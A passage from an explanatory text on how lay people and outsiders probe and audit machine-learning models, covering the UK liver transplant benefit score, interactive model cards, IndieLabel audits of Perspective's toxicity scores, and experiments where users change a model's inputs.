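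In simulation, the correction gave younger patients a smaller share of livers. People with cancer made up 21% of the list and had received 12% of the livers that year. Under the new version, they received 15%. Because they tend to be older, the share going to people aged 60 or over was 45%, compared with 38% in reality, and the share going to people aged 17 to 39 was 14% instead of 16%. The results paper noted the effect on younger patients, and the working group recommended the change anyway. Neither version removed the five-year limit.

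### The case for the score

Supporters of the scheme mainly argue that fewer people died waiting for a liver. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), written by people who developed and monitored the scheme, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse.

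It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the score, because the UK switched from regional to national sharing at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect this switch may have helped patients in regions that had been short of livers. Later results are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, and some of those years overlap with the pandemic.

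In July 2023, The Lancet published replies to the letter on cancer, including *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader who commented on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, this reply argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. The reply also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. These are reasons to give some patients with cancer a lower priority, but they don't explain why adding cancer to an otherwise unchanged patient should lengthen predicted survival without a transplant. The same reader says a second reply warned that MELD, a severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients.

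The disagreement about age is partly about what the score is for. NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the system must prevent deaths on the waiting list. If that is the only aim, it makes sense for young people who can survive longer to wait longer. But the agency also promises more years of life from each liver in its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, and the five-year limit is a serious flaw for that aim. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that young patients often deteriorate while they wait, which makes a later transplant less likely to succeed. A calculator can show that age lowers the score, but people still have to decide which aim should come first.

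### Was it really impossible to score high enough under 45?

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, said in the Financial Times that for anyone under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible" to score high enough for priority.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this kind of claim is false, and Narayanan and colleagues added the reply to their essay. Over the previous three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most. Another 285 in that age group had received livers in other ways. For example, the most urgent patients have a separate list, and transplant centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

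Those 133 transplants disprove the word "impossible", but they don't show that young people had a fair chance, because the number leaves out how many were waiting. The ninety-month review counts 2,389 livers that went to patients through score-based offers, or about 320 a year. The 133 transplants average 44 a year, about 14% of that annual figure. People aged 17 to 39 made up 17% of the patients in the 2018–19 data. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and ignore how ill people were, but it suggests that young adults got somewhat less than their share and that the score didn't shut them out.

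A user could easily reach Trivedi's conclusion with the calculator. Someone who entered 20 typical patients in their thirties would probably see mostly low scores and might decide that no young person could ever score highly. But "no matter how ill" also covers people with much worse blood results, whom the user never entered. A false sense of coverage can make people too sure that a model is at fault, as well as too sure that it works. The calculator also can't show what score is high enough, because that depends on who else is waiting.

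The BBC's headline that young people wait four times longer may have a similar problem. According to the article, people aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than those over 60, and this gap had grown to 156 days. The gap had almost quadrupled, but the article gives no figures showing that the wait itself was four times as long.

The evidence supports the narrower criticism that a typical patient under 50 has to be much more ill than a typical patient over 60 to get the same score. That criticism is still serious, and the figure of 133 transplants does not refute it.

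### Whether the score counts as AI

The reader who summarised the Lancet replies also objected that calling Cox regression "AI" was "itself a kind of snake oil". The summary of Harrison's own research project in the Health Research Authority's *Patient and transplant staff experiences with TBS* also states that the score is not AI, but that it may raise the same problems, such as opacity and the difficulty of informed consent. Narayanan and colleagues use "AI" loosely, to mean a data-derived formula too complex for a doctor or patient to work out mentally.

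The objection is reasonable, but it makes little difference to testing the score, since black-box testing works the same way for any kind of model. The kind of model matters more for access. A regression is small enough for other researchers to rebuild as a web app once they have its coefficients. If a hospital used a large commercial model, its patients could try it only if the model's owner let them.

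### The review and what has changed since

NHS Blood and Transplant formally reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. In April, seven patient groups sent a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but they asked for a peer review of the calculation and a clear public explanation of it. They also asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age, quoting the Edinburgh study as evidence. They wanted the score to look beyond five years, now that more data existed, and to take patients' quality of life into account. They also asked whether the 2022 revision had helped patients with cancer.

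The review committee's draft recommendations, which patients saw in September 2025, went a long way towards meeting these requests. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood, describes the main ones:

- The new scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable".
- The score should reflect need, including quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD covers.
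- Patients and others should have a tool for calculating scores.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority.

The third recommendation would create an official version of what Harrison's team had built. The wording on age would still allow it to count in some adjusted form. A score based on need would not automatically help younger patients, because predicted survival without a transplant accounted for almost all of the age gap in the Edinburgh study.

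Putting the recommendations into practice has been slow. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still examining what effect they would have (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, 2025). In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would come next. Ian Rowe, a co-author of both the cancer letter and the age study, is one of the two people in charge of implementation.

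PSC Support had reason to be impatient, since changes that officials had agreed to more than five years earlier were still not in place. The policy in force from October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), still ranks most adult patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. The score now uses 16 facts about the patient, still including age, and six about the donor. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 journal paper, also describes the score as the current method.

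## Interactive model cards tested with business analysts

Harrison's team had to rebuild the liver score before patients could try it. Developers can spare outsiders that work by including a what-if tool in the documentation they publish with a model. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) describes such documentation and two small studies of how people reacted to it.

### What a model card is

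A model card is a one- or two-page document that describes a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). It has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant groups and conditions, performance measures, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results by slice, with confidence intervals to show how uncertain each number is. In their sample card for a smile detector, "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall error rate would have hidden. They also suggested adding a slider for the decision threshold to digital cards. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

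Many developers leave out the parts of a model card that a cautious user needs most. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards from 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% on evaluation. The evaluations tended to give results only for the whole test set. Cards for popular models are fuller. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 of them and found that 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

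### What the interactive card added

Crisan and colleagues chose a model that labels a sentence as positive or negative, which a company might use to sort customer comments. It is a version of the language model DistilBERT, trained further on sentences from film reviews. Its standard card on Hugging Face already had a box for trying out one sentence. The prototype put a plainer version of the card's text in one part of the screen and added several ways to test the model in another:

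- **Default slices.** A chart shows the model's results on sentences with words related to groups that US law protects from discrimination, such as those defined by race, gender or veteran status.
- **Custom slices.** The user can define other slices of the training and test data.
- **The user's own sentences.** The user writes a sentence or fills in a template, sees the model's answer, and accepts or disputes it.
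- **The user's own dataset.** The user can upload a file of examples, and the chart adds the results.
- **Warnings.** The card warns the user when a slice has too few examples or the training data are old.

The default slices are narrower than their names suggest. The prototype created them with a toolkit introduced in *Robustness Gym* (2021). In that paper's example, a gender slice is a search for sentences containing "her" or "she". Such a slice tests the model on sentences about women, whoever wrote them, so it can't show whether the model misreads women's own writing.

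When a user disputes an answer with the dispute button, the card records the user's choice as the correct label for that sentence but doesn't change the model. The chart's accuracy figure for a user's own sentences is therefore the share of answers that the user agreed with. Two analysts who read the same sarcastic sentence differently would get different results.

### Ten experts and a very small slice

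Before building the working version, Crisan and colleagues showed a mock-up made of linked slides to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. In hour-long interviews, the experts thought aloud as they explored the mock-up, the standard card and a static report of results by slice. All ten doubted that an analyst without training would understand the model card or know how to act on it. Eight said the mock-up's layout helped them notice information they had missed in the standard card and the static report.

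One expert thought the model did well on one slice, then revised that judgement after seeing how few examples the slice contained. The static report showed the number of examples in the rightmost column, and participants suggested making that number more prominent.

Accuracy on such a small slice can be misleading. Suppose the model mislabels one in four sentences about veterans, and the test data contain five such sentences. The model has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of labeling all five correctly, in which case the card would show 100% accuracy for a group on which the model does badly. With 50 sentences, a perfect score would almost never happen.

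Small slices can also hide a fault even when the score isn't perfect. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an experiment that planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes. A statistical test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the test can't confirm a gap, which is better than letting readers assume the group is fine. Developers can also get more out of the data they have by using a regression instead of the usual separate calculation for each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) takes this approach and reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 examples.

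The prototype's warning appears when a slice falls below a set size, so it would have helped the expert who overlooked the number. It doesn't show whether the examples resemble the users' own material. A slice of 500 film-review sentences would trigger no warning, even though the model's results on them might be a poor guide to how it handles complaints to an insurance company.

### Who the 20 analysts were and what they said

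For the second study, Crisan and colleagues advertised on a recruitment platform, and 176 people responded. They excluded 89 who never used machine-learning or language models and 28 who had a degree-level education in machine learning, statistics or computer science. They sorted the remaining 59 by how often they used programming tools, and chose ten who rarely or never used them and ten who used them daily or weekly.

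Although the participants lacked formal training, 11 of the 20 had "advanced" or "expert" proficiency in machine learning or data science, according to the paper's table of participants. Their job titles included machine learning researcher and machine learning developer. A rejected borrower or a patient would probably find the same card harder to use.

Each session lasted an hour. The analyst explored the standard card while thinking aloud, watched a demonstration of the interactive one, explored that too, and then discussed its usability, functions, safety and ethics.

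| What the analysts said | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The interactive card was easier to read and understand | 18 |
| It would help them share information with other people | 18 |
| The visual and interactive elements helped them | 16 |
| Being able to add examples helped them | 15 |
| They would use the card in their daily work | 15 |
| Text, visuals and options together were too much | 4 |

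After reading the standard model card, almost half the analysts couldn't say correctly what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly weren't confident. Sixteen analysts also suggested improvements.

The interviews are good evidence that the standard card was hard to understand, but they don't show how much the interactive features helped. Participants all saw the interactive card after learning about the same model from the standard card, and only the interactive card came with a demonstration. The interactive card also had clearer language and a better layout, and participants preferred it "with or without interactivity". Crisan and colleagues point out that developers could add many of these improvements to an ordinary card. *MetaGAI* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as showing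 that interactive cards better support users' understanding of model behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the interviews justify.

A second group liked the prototype less. For its *User Studies*, Hugging Face asked eight people, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager, about three card formats. A few really liked the interactive card, but most found it overwhelming. Several suggested adding it to a basic card as an extra layer for advanced readers. Both groups were small, so the share of people who would find the interactive card overwhelming remains very uncertain.

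### What they did with their own sentences

The analysts largely preferred their own sentences to the card's templates for ethically difficult cases. They liked being able to try an idea without installing the model and writing code. One said the tests let them see whether the model was working instead of just taking the developer's word for it, and that the card gave "more assurance that this is the right model or not". Another imagined using six or seven open cards to rule out unsuitable models.

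Crisan and colleagues don't list the sentences that the analysts typed or say which conclusions were right. The model did have a serious fault. According to its current card, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, "This film was filmed in France" gets a positive score of 0.89, while the same sentence with Afghanistan gets 0.08, though the country's name shouldn't make a neutral statement negative. Anyone could discover this by testing two sentences, if they thought to change the country. The developers added the warning to the card in March 2022, probably after the interviews, since the paper came out that June.

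The study doesn't show whether analysts using the card found real faults in the model or judged correctly how far their test results generalized. The researchers did not count how many analysts discovered the effect of the country. They also did not ask each analyst to predict the model's accuracy on untried sentences, so they had no predictions to compare with the results. Later experiments with dashboards measured over-reliance, but this study did not.

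Studies of documentation can measure performance as well as opinions. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, gave 235 people either a short, static card about a proposed AI system or a full report, and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing the system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This shows that the card improved their work on a realistic task, though not that they could find a faulty model.

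Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log also tried the sentence box informally, without a researcher present, and discussed the results in the comments on *Annals of AI bias* (2023). The same sentiment model rated wanting to buy a car as negative and having bought one as positive. It gave "Let's go eat babies" a positive score of 0.972 and rated a proposal to go out for barbecue almost entirely negative.

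The analysts found odd answers easily but had trouble explaining them. One attributed the problem to workers who had labelled a collection of tweets, although the model's card lists a different dataset, made up of sentences from film reviews. The input box shows only the model's answer, so the analyst couldn't have used it to catch the mistake. Messages about dinner plans are also out-of-distribution inputs for a model trained on film reviews. Their strange scores are a good reason not to use the model on restaurant messages, but they don't show how well it handles reviews.

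### Productive skepticism

Crisan and colleagues hoped that interactive cards would encourage what they call productive skepticism, an attitude neither too dismissive of a model nor too trusting. People often hold on to the first number they see, which is known as anchoring. An analyst who reads that the sentiment model is 91% accurate may keep that figure in mind even when it doesn't fit the analyst's own data. Experimenting with examples might reduce this effect.

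After the expert interviews, the team wrote four guidelines for interactive cards, one of which addresses this attitude. Designers should choose the order, wording and layout carefully, and test whether readers interpret the information correctly. Interactive features should be easy to find and help people form an idea of how the model works. Important information should come with guidance that readers can act on, such as warnings and prompts. Finally, the defaults should encourage skepticism, because some readers will never change them. The slices for protected groups were meant as a starting point for this.

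The analysts had mixed reactions to those slices. One said the categories had made them curious. Another said that protected classes on the card "make me think that things are headed in the right direction". The presence of a test reassured this analyst, regardless of its result. Two analysts worried that more guidance on ethics and safety could give people a false sense of security. Only four thought the card's ethical examples could stimulate discussion.

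They had reason to worry, because a model can perform well on the default slices and still have faults elsewhere. *Robustness Gym* describes a three-hour session with a member of the team behind a commercial sentiment model. The researchers first tested sentences containing nine words related to identity and found no drop in performance. After talking to the team member, they tested slices by topic and found drops of up to 18%. Of the 172 slices they tested, 12 had significantly worse results.

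Equal results across groups also don't prove that a model is fair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that they are an unreliable guide when the data reflect existing inequalities. Similarly, the Boston police records could make a model that copied unjustified frisks look accurate.

*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) points out a more basic problem with relying on exploration, which is that people who trust a model too much have no motive to start testing it. It suggests showing the model's limits without requiring interaction. The guideline on defaults already partly addresses this problem, but a default has to show something worrying to have much effect on these readers. For this model, the scores for France and Afghanistan would make a better default than a chart on which every group looks fine. One expert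 wanted the card to suggest which slices to examine, and later tools have developed this idea much further.

### Standard documentation or personal exploration

One of the ten experts insisted that model cards should stay standardized, and that designers should keep interactive features visibly separate because they add a subjective element. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted cards to let people compare models, but if one analyst tries ten sentences on model A and another tries ten different ones on model B, their results can't show which model is better. The prototype follows the expert's advice by separating the fixed overview from the user's own tests. Its designers deliberately left out comparisons between models.

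In practice, however, standard cards are hard to compare. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card, and that the cards had a median length of about 238 words and little common structure. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published draft templates for documenting models and datasets, which it hopes will lead to a voluntary standard. Templates can get developers to answer the same questions, but an insurance analyst still couldn't learn from the answers how a film-review model handles the complaints their company receives.

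An analyst could label 200 complaints once, upload them as a dataset, and test every candidate model on the same file. The results would be comparable across models and based on inputs that matter to the company. Sentences typed on the spot would still be useful for finding problems, and the analyst could add the most revealing ones to the file.

The main practical objection is the extra engineering work. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) notes that interactive documentation can serve several audiences at once but takes more work to build and maintain than a static document. For example, by May 2025 the prototype's public copy, Hugging Face's *interactive-model-cards*, displayed the message "Build error", and nobody had changed the code for almost three years.

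## Lay audits of a comment-toxicity model with IndieLabel

Checking how a model treats every comment on a subject can require thousands of labels, and few people outside a company would do that much work for free. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this problem in *End-User Audits* with IndieLabel, a web app in which a person rates a few dozen comments. The app then predicts how that person would rate the rest and shows where the predictions differ from the model's scores.

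They tested Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective scores a piece of text between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. News publishers such as The New York Times and El País have used it to pick out comments for human review or to reject them automatically. Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day.

Experts had already audited Perspective, but experts test only for problems they think of. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that expert audits can fail when the auditors lack the cultural knowledge to look in the right places. Lam, Pan and colleagues, in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, give the example of Twitter's automatic image cropping. Twitter had apparently tested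 it for racial and gender bias and found none, but in 2020 users noticed that it tended to focus on white faces.

### From a few ratings to thousands

The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", according to *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the line between toxic and nontoxic. However, the code that Lam, Gordon and colleagues published as *IndieLabel* requires at least 40 ratings.

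IndieLabel predicts the user's other ratings by collaborative filtering, a method film sites use for recommendations. It finds annotators whose past ratings resemble the user's and assumes they will agree with the user on other comments too. The annotators rated comments to create training data for toxicity models. Developers often merge these ratings into one label per comment, but IndieLabel needs the separate ratings and a record of who gave each one.

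In this invented example, ratings run from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Comments B and C contain a reclaimed slur, a word once used against a group and now used by some of its members among themselves. Maya, the user, has rated only A and B.

| | A: plain insult | B: joke with a reclaimed slur | C: greeting with the same slur | D: polite hint that immigrants are dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
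| Ana | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maya | 3 | 1 | ? | ? |

To measure how much each annotator differs from Maya, add up the gaps between their ratings of A and B:

- Ana: 0 + 1 = 1
- Ben: 0 + 3 = 3
- Chloe: 2 + 1 = 3

Then give each annotator a weight of 1 / (1 + difference), so that people who rate like Maya count for more. Ana gets 1/2, and Ben and Chloe get 1/4 each. Maya's predicted ratings are the weighted averages:

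C: (1/2 × 0) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/4 × 2) = 1.5

D: (1/2 × 4) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.5

The plain average of the three annotators' ratings is 2 for both comments. A model that learned this average would seem too harsh on C and too lenient on D by Maya's standards, although she hasn't read either comment.

IndieLabel trains a model on the ratings instead of using this formula, but it depends on the same assumption. If Maya had misread B and given it a 4, Ben would have become her closest match. The predictions would have been 3.1 for C and 1.4 for D, reversing both of her complaints. One mistake would matter less among 20 or 40 ratings.

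Training takes about 30 seconds. The user then chooses a topic from a menu or creates one, typically as a short string of related words. A chart shows where Perspective's scores for comments on that topic agree or disagree with the user's predicted ratings. The user reads some of these comments, selects examples, and adds notes on why they are or aren't toxic to produce a report for the developer. According to Stanford HAI, an audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

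### What 17 people found

Lam and colleagues tested IndieLabel with 17 people who had no technical background. The published code includes the study's pages for a tutorial, audits with a fixed task, and an open-ended audit. Participants did the fixed task with a model of their own opinions and with one based on groups they selected.

Lam and colleagues note that earlier research had found that Perspective tended to rate comments as more toxic if they mentioned a race or gender or used expressions typical of African American English. The 17 participants independently found the same kinds of problems that experts had. They also reported that Perspective was too lenient on veiled hate, which stigmatises a group without openly abusing it. They thought it was too harsh on reclaimed slurs and on discussions of sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

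Lam and colleagues call some of these faults "previously underreported", which is a safer claim than Stanford HAI's that nobody had flagged them before. Other companies' moderation services also tend to miss veiled hate and flag reclaimed slurs, so the participants were probably describing more than their own tastes.

These audits are better evidence that lay users can find faults than the interviews about interactive model cards, because the participants made specific complaints that a developer could check. But 17 people are too few to estimate how often an ordinary user would find something important.

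### How far to trust the predicted opinions

Most of the opinions in an IndieLabel chart are predictions. Stanford HAI reports that the team showed that 20 ratings were enough to train a model that predicts a user's labels on a much larger dataset.

A larger survey also suggests that you can learn a lot about a person from a few ratings. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each. Using each person's own ratings to adjust Perspective's decision threshold improved its accuracy by 86% on average, while adjusting it for each demographic group improved accuracy by only 22%. These appear to be relative gains, not the share of comments the model classified correctly.

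Even fairly accurate predictions can produce a misleading list of faults. Suppose Maya would disagree with Perspective about 100 of 1,000 comments, and IndieLabel correctly predicts whether she would call a comment toxic 80% of the time, whether or not she agrees with Perspective. The chart would show 80 of the 100 real disagreements. It would also show 180 false disagreements among the 900 comments on which she agrees with Perspective. Only 80 of the 260 disagreements shown, or 31%, would be real.

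IndieLabel partly deals with this by having users read comments before reporting them. Maya would notice that she agreed with Perspective about many of the 260 and leave those out of her report. She can also rate more comments to improve the predictions. But she has no particular reason to look for the 20 disagreements the chart missed, and the chart would still show the wrong size for the problem. A careful user could rate 50 randomly chosen comments on a topic without seeing the predictions, then check how many predictions were right.

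The errors could be worst for users whose views are unusual among the annotators. If no annotator in the toy example had objected to comment D, any weighted average would have predicted that Maya didn't object either. IndieLabel's real model is more flexible, but it also learns from the annotators' ratings. A method based on similar annotators may badly predict the opinions of people who recognise an insult that most readers miss, and they are among the people Lam and colleagues most wanted to hear from. If few annotators recognise the insult, the predictions will tend to be wrong in the same direction across the whole topic, so adding more comments won't cancel the errors out.

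### Comments that aren't in the dataset

IndieLabel users search a file of existing comments, whereas What-If Tool users can edit an input and run the model again. Searching real comments avoids impossible inputs such as the 22-year-old with 30 years in a job. But users can't use IndieLabel to test how Perspective handles a kind of abuse that doesn't appear in the file.

The way Kumar and colleagues collected their comments can affect the results of an audit. The comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan between December 2019 and August 2020, so they can't contain slang that appeared in 2022. The researchers also deliberately included more comments with middling Perspective scores, because raters disagreed most about those. About 35% of the final set had scores between 0.6 and 0.8. This makes the set good for studying disagreement, but a user could dispute a much larger share of its comments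 than of those on an ordinary news site.

Defining topics by a few words also makes some faults easier to find than others. A user can easily search for a slur, but veiled hate often contains no distinctive word, so they may have to read many innocent comments to find it. Participants did find examples of veiled hate, but when a topic appears to have no disagreements, its keywords may have missed them.

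Stanford HAI quotes Lam as saying that the method could be adapted to a social media feed or a model that rates job applicants, as long as someone builds the system around that model. It would suit some models much better than others, because collaborative filtering needs many people's separate judgements. A bank's loan model learns instead from whether borrowers repaid, so predicting Dana's opinion of 1,000 other applicants wouldn't show whether they would have repaid.

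### When a disagreement is an error

Perspective's score can be accurate even when Maya disagrees with it, because the score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. If a comment scores 0.70 and the score is accurate, about three readers in ten will not find it toxic, and Maya may be one of them.

Combining many people's ratings can show that a score is wrong by this standard. Kumar and colleagues found that when Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed. The exact share depends on how toxic a comment has to be to count as toxic, but a gap that large suggests the scores were too high for these participants.

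There may be no single right answer for the model to match. Kumar and colleagues found that all five ratings of a comment were identical for only 15% of the comments in the survey, although the extra borderline comments probably lowered that figure. LGBTQ+ people's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times those of other people. Yet some of IndieLabel's users wanted Perspective to be more lenient on reclaimed slurs. A platform couldn't satisfy both preferences by moving one threshold, because a higher threshold would let through more abuse along with the reclaimed words.

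Members of the affected group also disagree with one another, so consulting them doesn't give a single answer. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some LGBTQ+ people, Black people and women have reclaimed, in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They chose 100 posts for each slur and had members of the relevant group judge them. Agreement was very low, between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so these figures may not hold for the wider communities.

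Some of this disagreement comes from missing information. A slur may be affectionate from a friend and threatening from a stranger, but the text often doesn't show who wrote it. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the author didn't. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the answers better when the annotators assumed an outsider had written the post. This supports the complaint that Perspective is too harsh on reclaimed slurs, but it also suggests that interpreting the text better wouldn't completely fix the problem.

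IndieLabel's participants also disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed from their community altogether. According to Stanford HAI, Lam thinks developers should understand such differences and then decide openly how their system should behave. When participants agree that the system is failing, she sees a clear argument for changing it.

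This is a sensible way to use the reports, but agreement among a few participants is weak evidence if they have similar views. People who dislike hearing about racism could agree that Perspective is too lenient on posts about it. The developer still has to ask why they object and whether the platform's rules support the objection. The model is wrong to flag a survivor's account of sexual assault as toxic if the rules allow people to discuss the subject, even if many users would prefer not to read it. If the rules don't say whether members of a group may use a reclaimed slur, the platform has to decide that before anyone can judge whether the model was wrong.

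Common training methods hide this choice by treating the most popular label as the truth, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation*. Mitchell Gordon, one of IndieLabel's creators, objected that "voice matters". An IndieLabel report at least lets the developer see a minority view.

### Who receives the reports, and the end of Perspective

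Lam would prefer companies to run these audits before they release a model, while the people reading the reports can still change it. An outside organisation could run them if it obtained a suitable dataset, but it would have to rely on public pressure to get anything fixed. Lam and colleagues released a public version of IndieLabel with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which lets users submit reports to the alliance's database of AI faults. Deng (2025) presented WeAudit, a tool for auditing generative AI that also lets users discuss one another's findings.

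Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. People will still be able to compare their own ratings with the Perspective scores that researchers have saved for millions of comments, but nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to test the model on new comments, including kinds that the saved datasets lack.

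## Experiments on what lay people learn by changing inputs

Two experiments randomly assigned some people to a tool that let them change a model's inputs and others to one that did not. In the experiment about university admissions, people who could change the inputs became better at predicting what a model would do. In the experiment about criminal defendants and short biographies, they made no better decisions than people with a fixed display. The studies of the What-If Tool, interactive model cards and IndieLabel included no such comparison, so it is hard to tell how much their participants learned from changing inputs.

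### Learning to predict an admissions model

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested how well lay people could learn the behaviour of a model for admitting students to a master's programme. They recruited 202 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 199 who passed an attention check. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

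The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as grades and test scores, to choose one of four answers from "strong reject" to "strong accept". It was linear, like the loan formula. The researchers invented 100 applicants to match a real university's published statistics, and two of the researchers labelled the applicants by hand to create the training data.

Participants with an interactive display could edit an applicant and see the new decision, while those with a static display could only browse ready-made applicants. Half the displays of each kind also showed the model's workings in a bar chart of how much each fact contributed. A control group saw only a list of the facts the model used.

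Everyone then answered 12 questions about the model:

- Three asked whether raising one attribute would help an applicant, hurt them or make no difference. The researchers hid the names of these attributes, because anyone could guess that higher grades help.
- Four asked which of several changes would help most, such as 15 more points on a verbal test or on a maths test.
- Five asked what the model would decide about an applicant, or which of three applicants had the best chance.

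| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, workings shown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues estimated that interaction added about two correct answers (2.06) and that showing the workings added about one (1.09). The benefits calculated from the averages in the table are smaller, at 1.5 to 1.8 answers for interaction and 0.6 to 0.8 for showing the workings. The published figures seem to come from a comparison that combines the control group with the people who had a static display and hidden workings. Interaction clearly helped on either calculation, but the evidence that showing the workings helped is weaker.

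The paper estimates that interaction also took 4.75 minutes longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. The paper describes participants as using the displays to answer the quiz, which suggests that the tool was still open. If so, people could have entered the details of the applicant in a question and read off the decision. The average of about seven correct answers suggests that most people didn't do this consistently.

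People with interactive displays rated their own understanding half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Showing the model's workings raised test scores but not these ratings, perhaps because the chart made the model look complicated. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score higher, so a user's confidence is a poor measure of what they have learned.

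None of the displays changed how much people trusted the model. Some participants disliked the idea of a machine deciding on admissions, however well they understood it, and one thought an algorithm would miss exceptional cases. Others distrusted the model because of the attributes with hidden names, which may have lowered trust in every group. We also can't tell from the experiment how much trust the model deserved, because participants never had to say when it was wrong.

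### Deciding about familiar and unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, scored people against the true answer, whereas the admissions quiz scored them against the model's prediction. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. Each task had 1,296 participants, also from Mechanical Turk.

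Liu and colleagues created unfamiliar cases by leaving some of the data out of training. They trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore out-of-distribution inputs. They tried several ways of splitting the data and chose ones where the models performed much worse on the unfamiliar cases, so that any effect on people would be easier to see. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

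The table gives the accuracy of people without any help and of the model on the same cases.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the two tasks about defendants, random guessing would be right half the time, so the models were nearly useless for young defendants.

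Other participants got help from the model. A static display showed its prediction and coloured the facts or words that counted for and against it. The interactive version also let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography. It added a table of numerical weights as well, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of changing inputs. Participants practised on five or six examples before making their 20 decisions. Some had the interactive version only for practice, and others had it throughout.

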